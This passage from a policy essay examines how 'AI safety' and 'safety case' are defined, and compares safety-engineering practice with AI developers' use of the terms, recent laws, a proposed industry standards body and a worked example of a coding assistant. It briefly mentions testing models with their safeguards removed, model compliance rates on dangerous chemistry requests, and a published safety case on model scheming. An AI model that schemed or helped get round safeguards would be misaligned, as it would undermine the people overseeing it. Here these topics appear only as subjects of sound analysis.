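- **Systemic injustice.** The word now covers harm to whole groups and institutions, such as discrimination or damage to democracy. The UK government's AI Safety Institute listed systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the matters relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, asked the government to adopt an "expansive" definition.
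- **Existential risk.** Many researchers, AI companies and campaigning organisations use "AI safety" for the prevention of human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI.

The vertical creep concerns mental wellbeing. Some researchers want safety tests for chatbots to cover their effects on users' moods, and others have proposed testing for offensive language. Fearnley and Habli also cite the EU's AI Act, which bans certain manipulative systems if they are likely to cause psychological harm. The Act doesn't define "psychological harm", and some scholars think the term should include effects on general mental health.

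On this account, the meaning changed for several reasons, and developers were only one of the groups involved. Fearnley and Habli consider the technology the most important reason. A nuclear control system could not befriend a lonely teenager or flood an election with fake news, so engineers did not need a concept of safety that covered such harms. Governments and academics then extended the word to harms they wanted developers to take seriously. Some of these groups were trying to place more duties on AI companies, so it is hard to describe their broader use of the word as revisionism on the companies' behalf.

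"Creep" may not be quite the right word either. It suggests that one group gradually widened its own concept, but Fearnley and Habli mostly compare safety engineers with people who write about AI, and acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly tracking a change of context. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". If so, AI researchers used the word "safety" for a different concern from the beginning, rather than starting with the engineers' definition and adding existential risk to it.

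Extinction is also an odd example of a new kind of harm, because safety engineering has always tried to prevent deaths. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human control and purpose. Those harms are new, but extinction is still death, on a new scale and with much weaker evidence about how likely it is.

Khlaaf has also moved away from the baseline. The sample hazard in her 2023 paper is a language model whose biased outputs harm some groups more than others. She rates its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. She also wants developers to consider how an AI system affects people according to their caste, religion or migration status. Much of this is horizontal creep by Fearnley and Habli's measure.

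She therefore objects to the kind of claim AI developers make, not to the range of harms they consider. A developer could adopt the widest list of harms, including discrimination and loneliness, and still have weak evidence about them because it tests only whether its model gives the intended answers. An engineer could consider only deaths and injuries but examine thoroughly how they might happen.

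#### What a wider meaning gains and loses

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is an improvement overall, but they list benefits and drawbacks. One benefit is that people managing risk will look at more of the ways an AI system can hurt someone, and at how those risks interact. Another is that when "safety" could mean almost anything, whoever writes a safety case has a reason to state which harms it covers, why those were chosen and who bears the remaining risk.

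The second benefit depends on readers insisting on it. A developer can also exploit the ambiguity by calling a model "safe" and letting each reader assume that the word covers whatever worries them most.

The main drawback they describe is conflict within the field. After the British government's AI summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the concept of safety had been stretched to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point by asking readers to imagine that the American agency that protects workers from physical harm also had to prevent discrimination and find work for people who had been laid off. Other researchers object to the emphasis on existential risk and don't want their work associated with the movements that promote it.

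A broad concept of safety also makes trade-offs harder to see. If privacy, fairness and physical safety all count as "safety", a developer that improves one at the expense of another can truthfully report that it has made the model safer. Fearnley and Habli mention the related problem of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

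### A field of research and a property of a system

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad usage. They argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. They compare this with the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. That view would be the same as theirs if it meant only that both fields try to reduce harm, so it must mean that AI safety researchers have to use engineering methods, such as hazard identification and risk analysis.

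They think that this requirement would exclude a good deal of work that most people regard as central to AI safety:

- theoretical arguments that an intelligent system might seek power whatever its final goal is;
- attempts to estimate the probability of such dangers;
- philosophical work on what it would mean for AI to be aligned;
- proposals for governing AI, such as requiring a licence to train a model that uses a very large amount of computing power.

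They judge the competing definitions by how well each explains why these projects belong together and how much each would reduce harm, and they prefer the broad definition on both counts. They argue that a research community would do better to choose projects by how much harm they might prevent than to rule some out because of their methods.

The second argument is nearly true by definition, because it assumes that researchers can tell which projects would prevent the most harm. A safety engineer could reply that hazard analysis is a way to find this out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini may also make safety engineering sound narrower than it is. Dobbe quotes Leveson's description of system safety, which includes political processes, managers' interests and the effects of the law. A licensing scheme would easily fit that description. An argument about power-seeking fits less well, although it could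 be a first step in identifying a hazard.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition excludes research on whether a government has a legitimate right to use AI for certain decisions, and on how to do justice to people AI has already harmed, because neither is mainly about preventing harm. But it gives no support to developers who consider only catastrophes. They point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both appear in the text used to train them. They warn, and Khlaaf and Myers West would probably agree, that if "AI safety" means only future disasters, developers could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

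The philosophers and the engineers, however, are mostly answering different questions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field of research, while Khlaaf and Dobbe define a property that a system may or may not have. Someone can do valuable AI safety research without making any particular system safe, just as a scientist can spend a career in cancer research without curing anyone. It is reasonable to call a study of alignment "AI safety research", but a good result in that study does not show that a hospital can safely use the model.

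A company can easily shift from one meaning to the other. Suppose it announces that its safety team spent six months testing a new model and found no serious problems. "Safety" here is the name of a team, which may have tested only for alignment and dangerous capabilities. Although the company has said nothing false, many readers will take the announcement to mean that the model is safe to use, which the company has not shown.

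### Engineers who want a new definition

Koopman and Widen know how engineers traditionally define safety, and they think the definitions in the car industry's standards are no longer good enough. They started from problems with real vehicles, such as the robotaxis that got in the way of San Francisco's fire crews. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it does not easily deal with a car that blocks a fire engine by stopping as its designers intended.

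They also think that adding up deaths and injuries can hide unfairness. They imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people used to die each year, including 10 pedestrians, then 50 would die now, including 20 pedestrians. Many people would refuse to call that technology acceptably safe, despite the lower total. In San Francisco, 11 of the 74 incidents that the fire department reported took place around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district, even though the companies could have tested their cars elsewhere.

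Koopman and Widen therefore propose that a system is acceptably safe if it meets all its "safety constraints", which are limits that the people affected may place on its risks or on other aspects of its behaviour. These constraints might set a maximum rate of deaths, require the system to obey traffic law, or protect a group that already faces more danger than others. Their definition of a loss includes harmful effects on society as well as injuries and damage. Fearnley and Habli could have used this as another example of horizontal creep, and it comes from within safety engineering.

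Koopman and Widen would drop the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. This would make the definition more demanding, because a manufacturer would have to show that its car responds acceptably even in conditions outside its limits. The change looks like support for AI developers, whom other engineers criticise for not specifying where and how people will use their models. But a developer who followed it could not excuse harm by saying that users had gone beyond the intended purpose.

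Koopman and Widen's proposal undermines the idea that safety had one settled meaning until AI companies interfered with it. It also shows how to change a definition responsibly. They list the existing wording, describe the incidents it covers badly, stay as close to it as they can and invite other engineers to disagree, so readers can easily tell the new meaning from the old one.

They also explain why the wording has to be explicit. They considered leaving the standards alone and encouraging engineers to read the old terms more broadly, but rejected this because companies have a strong incentive to choose whichever reading makes compliance cheapest. An AI developer has the same incentive when its customers and regulators accept the word "safe" without asking what it covers. Khlaaf's accusation is most convincing here. She and Myers West have not shown that developers replaced a fixed meaning,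 but a developer can still choose the meaning its existing tests happen to support, and leave out the people who might be harmed when the model does exactly what it was built to do.

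## Does the wording matter in practice?

A loose term does harm only if somebody makes a worse decision because of it. An official might approve a weak system, a researcher might misunderstand the method, a legislature might create an unenforceable duty, or a customer might trust a claim that means very little. Researchers have passed on doubtful ideas about safety cases, and journalists have reported a company's aspiration as a requirement. There is much less evidence that officials or legislatures have made worse decisions because of the term.

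### Do officials trust the name?

Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about defence, where they think the term could lead duty holders to approve AI systems with "only a veneer of safety". This could easily happen, because an official used to Defence Standard 00-56 expects a supplier's safety case to include a risk criterion agreed by the Ministry of Defence, and might not think to ask whether an AI company's document has one.

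But they do not name an official who made this mistake. Their closest example is Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to create a framework for evaluating general-purpose AI models. The task force tested for broad capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods, and the department followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This supports their complaint that the military tests the wrong things, but it does not show that the term "safety case" influenced anyone, because the task force openly described its approach as capabilities evaluation.

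Khlaaf and Myers West also mention a skeptical official, US Navy chief information officer Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. The term may also have less influence in the US than in Britain, where military suppliers write safety cases under contract.

An experiment could test whether the label misleads people. Khlaaf and Myers West do not cite one, but the design would be fairly simple. Researchers would write a sound document and a weak one that has no risk criterion, and give each to procurement officials under the title "safety case" or "test summary". They would then ask whether the officials would approve the system and what else they wanted to know. If the label misleads, officials will approve the weak document more often when it is titled "safety case". But experienced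 officials might approve it less often under that title, because the title might remind them what the document should contain. Software buyers and safety engineers might well react differently, so the researchers would have to test both.

### How a doubtful idea passes from paper to paper

According to Feakins and colleagues, two influential documents, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, define safety cases by citing Clymer and Buhl. Readers of these documents therefore learn about the method from AI papers instead of engineering ones. This does little harm when the AI paper is careful, as Buhl's is, but a mistake could spread the same way.

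Feakins and colleagues' main example is *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025). Bowen and colleagues want companies to test each model both without its safeguards and with them. The first test estimates what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards, and the second measures how well the safeguards work. One objection they consider is that one of these tests is enough. On this view, tests exist to support a safety case, and "testing can stop" once they have confirmed a single compelling one. A developer could make that case by showing either that its model lacks dangerous capabilities or that it reliably refuses dangerous requests.

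Feakins and colleagues call this a straw man and a questionable reading of what the Ministry of Defence requires. They are right about the Ministry, which expects suppliers and operators to keep reassessing equipment until they retire it. The stopping rule would also fail on the gas platform described earlier. The shut-off valves there are not enough on their own, so an operator who had tested only the valves could not stop at that point.

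But Feakins and colleagues also misdescribe the paper. They write that Bowen and colleagues attribute the stopping rule to the Ministry's 1997 standards, when Bowen and colleagues cite the Ministry only for a definition. Bowen and colleagues attribute the rule to an imagined opponent and argue against it. They reply that tests should also inform a developer's longer-term strategy, for instance by showing whether its safeguards will be good enough for a more capable model. This reply accepts the opponent's idea of a safety case, whereas a safety engineer would have said that the opponent had misunderstood the method. So Bowen and colleagues do misunderstand the method, but less than Feakins and colleagues suggest.

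Its origin is uncertain. Feakins and colleagues think it "feasible" that Bowen and colleagues took it from AI papers on safety cases. It could also have come from the definition, which requires a "comprehensive and compelling case" and doesn't mention the rest of the system's life. Someone who read only that sentence might reasonably conclude that the work ends once the argument is convincing.

Bowen and colleagues recommend more testing than most companies were doing, so their misunderstanding did not lead them to give bad advice. The misunderstanding would do harm if a developer adopted the stopping rule. Bowen and colleagues report that Anthropic mainly published results for models without safeguards, while Google emphasised how often its models refused requests. This is consistent with the rule, but they do not show that either company was following it.

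In a case study, Bowen and colleagues also use the term loosely themselves, to mean only a good reason to think that a model is safe. They gave four models about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons, and 39 open-ended questions that resembled dangerous requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 55% of the multiple-choice questions right, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 45%, and each complied with 10–15% of the open-ended questions. Bowen and colleagues say these results present "an even stronger safety case" than those of OpenAI's o1, which knew more chemistry.

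Bowen and colleagues' discussion shows why a safety case in the engineering sense would have to justify a limit on dangerous knowledge. GPT-4o scored 70–75% and complied with half of the dangerous requests. If a score of 60% is already too high, OpenAI needed stronger safeguards before releasing GPT-4o in any form, but if scores up to 80% are acceptable, all four models might be suitable for release. They present the numbers as illustrations and do not choose between the two limits.

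Feakins and colleagues give two more examples of doubtful borrowing. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning successful safety case arguments into "hard standards", which would remove the flexibility that justified using safety cases. A regulator that followed this advice would gradually return to prescriptive rules, although engineers also turn their experience into standards. Another paper proposed a "national security safety case", although defence engineers have traditionally treated safety and security separately. This second example seems mostly a matter of naming, since engineers have also tried to combine the two.

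### What do AI laws ask for instead?

A law that requires a "safety case" without saying what one must contain could do more lasting damage than a research paper could. Britain's offshore regulations avoid this problem by listing the contents, and AI rules in California, the European Union and Australia avoid it by giving the main document a different name.

Bowen and colleagues say that California's Senate Bill 1047 required developers "to make a reasonable safety case", but the clause they quote does not use the term. It would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to implement measures that prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm. That is a duty to act carefully, not a duty to argue that a system is safe. A developer could take every reasonable precaution without writing anything down, or write a persuasive argument and then ignore it. Here the confusion affected only a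 description of a bill that the governor vetoed, but if officials confused the two duties, companies would not know what they had to produce.

California later passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law relies on companies to design ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, because companies know most about their own models. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

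Australia announced a stricter plan on 10 November 2026, after one of OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties". There is no draft bill yet, and the government has not said which companies or models the rules would cover.

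In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI make commitments about how they will manage serious risks. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, describes much of the Code's second draft. The table compares it with the other two sets of rules:

| Rules | Main document | Matters covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier AI framework | The company's ways of managing risk, with evidence | Government bodies can verify the company's claims |
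| EU Code of Practice, second draft | Safety and Security Framework, and a Model Report | How harm could come about, which levels of risk are unacceptable, and the risk with and without safeguards | The company gives the framework to the EU's AI Office |
| Australia, proposal | Safety and security framework | Governance, risk management and transparency | Independent evaluation and a new regulator |

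The word "framework" lacks the prestige that "safety case" gets from nuclear power and aviation. A framework is also less demanding than a safety case, because a company can follow its framework without ever arguing that a particular model is safe enough to release. This may change in California, where officials still have to decide how detailed the frameworks must be.

The European draft comes closest to a safety case, and it shows that rules can require most of what matters in one under another name. Companies would have to identify the series of events through which a model could cause each serious risk, which is a form of hazard identification. They would also have to define and justify levels of unacceptable risk, where possible on a "fixed and comparable scale" for all signatories. A shared scale would provide a risk criterion that no single developer had chosen, which AI safety cases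 usually lack. Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop some of these requirements.

#### Would a ban on false statements help?

A law against false or misleading statements could apply to an AI company's document whatever its title, provided the law covered statements about risk. If a company writes that its filter blocked 99 of every 100 harmful requests, investigators can check the claim against its test records. The statement "we have a safety case" is harder to disprove where no law defines the term, because the company can say the term meant whatever document it had produced.

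Offshore operators would find this defence much harder to use, because the regulations specify what a safety case must contain. Lawmakers who wanted to punish misuse of the label in AI would first have to define it. Alternatively, they could leave it undefined and require companies to make specific statements that could turn out to be false, such as what level of risk they accepted and who reviewed the decision.

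Defining "safety case" too early is risky. Ziosi warns that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they respond to AI prematurely, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. For instance, a legal definition based on today's inability arguments might fit badly once models are clearly capable of serious harm.

### Have public claims misled anyone?

The best evidence of actual confusion comes from the press. OpenAI described safety cases as an ideal in September 2026, but two Chinese news sites made them sound like a requirement. OpenAI itself dropped the qualification in November. The news sites' readers probably came away with a wrong idea of OpenAI's practice, but neither article provides evidence that anybody bought, approved or invested in something because of it.

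The word "safe" has already caused OpenAI legal trouble. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. "Stop calling it safe", he said in a video quoted by Mowshowitz, who was unsure whether the lawsuit had merit and thought it conflated many things. The attorney general also relied on OpenAI's own statements that AI could threaten human survival. He alleges that the public is being misled, and no court had yet ruled on his request. The lawsuit suggests that companies may one day have to explain in court what they meant by "safety case".

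### Could the planned standards body fix a definition?

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with other AI companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to unnamed sources cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

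Li Jia, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives a fuller account of the plan. SAFA would:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- clarify how companies should carry out the safety commitments they have already made;
- accredit auditors.

Two of the tasks on this list could lead to a definition of "safety case", although defining it is not itself a listed task. Google DeepMind commits to safety case reviews in its framework, and SAFA could hardly explain how to carry out that commitment without defining the term. Auditors also need to agree on what they are looking for. SAFA could take the structure of an assurance case from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 and add what the standard leaves out, especially a risk criterion and a reviewer.

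Setting the risk criterion would be the difficult part. The companies are modelling SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. SAFA would have no such supervisor. If it set an acceptable level of risk, the companies creating that risk would have a large say in that level, and Khlaaf and Myers West would have the same objection. The main improvement would be that a single developer could no longer choose a convenient level for one model.

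A definition from SAFA might also have limited reach, because a company that stayed out could keep using the term however it liked. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, and that critics fear the body could shut competitors out. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

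Competition law is another possible obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow exemption so that leading developers can coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Agreeing on the meaning of a technical term is presumably less risky than agreeing to slow down development. But a rule that kept a rival's product off the market because its safety case was inadequate could look like the kind of protection from competition that worries Ferguson.

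### The case for leaving the word alone

A document's title matters less than its content and how well it is reviewed. Under the European draft, documents with other titles are meant to cover hazards and risk levels. The Nimrod's safety case had the right title, but it was careless work that never properly assessed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, and its reviewers did not catch this. A government with a limited budget would probably do more good by hiring competent reviewers than by regulating what the documents are called.

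A demanding ideal may also improve practice before anyone meets it. Pistillo argues that companies' safety policies are too vague, too narrow and too hard for outsiders to check. People could reasonably disagree, for example, about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons meant in OpenAI's early policy. He proposes that companies commit to making safety cases at set milestones in a model's development and release. They would choose safeguards based on each case's conclusions and how much confidence it justified, then revise their policies accordingly.

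Suppose a developer reaches a milestone and finds that its safety argument depends on monitoring it does not trust. Under Pistillo's proposal, it would improve the monitoring and might also change its policy so that the next model had better monitoring from the start. The ideal of a safety case may have had a similar effect on OpenAI's September guidelines, because the company introduced dissent reports and executive vetoes while working towards safety cases. However, that summer's security incidents would have given it reason to introduce them anyway.

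The ideal can improve practice only if people can tell when a document falls short of it. If any set of test results counts as a safety case, a developer can pass every milestone without improving anything. People who value the term as an ideal therefore need a fairly strict definition too.

The worry about delay is more serious, because a developer that expects engineers to attack its use of the term may publish nothing. Outside reviewers could criticise Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming only because DeepMind had published it. If a strict rule on titles had kept that document private, the public would have known less about Gemini. But such a rule need not keep a document private if the developer can publish it under a different title.

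### Four remedies tried on one document

Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant to companies that run water and power networks. It publishes a thirty-page "Safety Case for Assistant 4", whose main claim is that the assistant could not help an amateur break into a control system. The model failed all 40 break-in exercises the developer gave it, and the document clearly explains why the exercises resemble real attacks.

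The developer chose its own criterion, which is that the model must succeed in fewer than 1 in 10 attempts. The test supports this. If the exercises are independent and the model's true success rate were 1 in 10, its chance of failing all 40 would be

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5%. But a water company might want a success rate below 1 in 100, and a model with that rate would fail all 40 exercises about two times in three. The developer would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident of meeting the stricter criterion.

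The document also leaves out other hazards, such as faulty code that shuts down a pump. The developer's own staff reviewed the document, and nobody has to revise it when the assistant gets new tools.

**A different name.** The developer could call the document a "cyber capability assessment". Feakins and colleagues recommend something similar for developers who use no safety engineering techniques and only present evidence at release. The water company would then have no reason to think a regulator had accepted the document. In the United States, where "safety case" may sound like slow European regulation, a plainer name could also make such documents easier to adopt. But the customer still wouldn't learn about the 1 in 10 criterion or the missing hazards from the new name. The next edition might even be worse, because people don't expect an assessment to contain an argument, so the developer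 could include only the 40 results.

A developer could qualify the name. A customer who reads "Partial safety case: cyberattacks by amateurs" can see straight away that the document does not cover faulty code. "Draft safety case" is less useful, since it could mean that a regulator has yet to accept the document or that only minor corrections remain. A developer could also leave the word "draft" on the cover for years. The greater problem is that other people tend to drop qualifications when they repeat what a developer wrote, as they did with OpenAI's September text. A salesperson would probably tell the water company that Assistant 4 "has a safety case".

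**A published checklist.** The developer could keep its title and put the seven features on the first page:

| Feature | Entry for Assistant 4 |
|---|---|
| Defined system and operating context | Yes: the current version and tools, as sold to network operators |
| Systematic hazard identification | No: cyberattacks by amateurs only |
| Risk criterion set outside the case | No: the developer chose "fewer than 1 in 10" |
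| Explicit argument from evidence to claim | Yes |
| Upkeep through the system's life | No |
| Named duty holder | No |
| Independent review with power to refuse | No: internal review only |

The customer can now see the main weaknesses without reading thirty pages. If other developers used the same list, customers could also compare their documents, which Pistillo says is hard with companies' present policies. But filling in the table could become a paperwork exercise. A developer that had briefly considered only two hazards might answer "yes" to hazard identification, so each entry should cite the pages that support it, and someone outside the company should check the entries.

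The strictest remedy would bar the developer from using the term "safety case" until an independent body had accepted the document. Customers would then know that any document with that name had been independently accepted. But this rule is stricter than engineering practice. An offshore operator submits a safety case to the regulator, so the document is a safety case before anyone accepts it, and remains one even if the regulator refuses it. It would make more sense to reserve the phrase "accepted safety case" and require the developer to state who accepted it and for what use.

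Somebody would also have to accept Assistant 4's safety case. The developer could pay an auditor, perhaps one accredited by SAFA, but an auditor who depends on the developer for work is a weaker check than a regulator. Australia's new regulator might eventually fill this role if it has the power to refuse a release, but the government has not yet said whether it will. Until then, under a strict rule, the developer would have to choose another title or wait, and the water company might have to decide without the document.

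For this document, the checklist is the most useful remedy, preferably under the "partial" title. The other remedies change what the customer assumes about who has approved the assistant, but only the checklist shows the 1 in 10 criterion to someone who can object to it. The water company could then ask for another 260 exercises before signing the contract.
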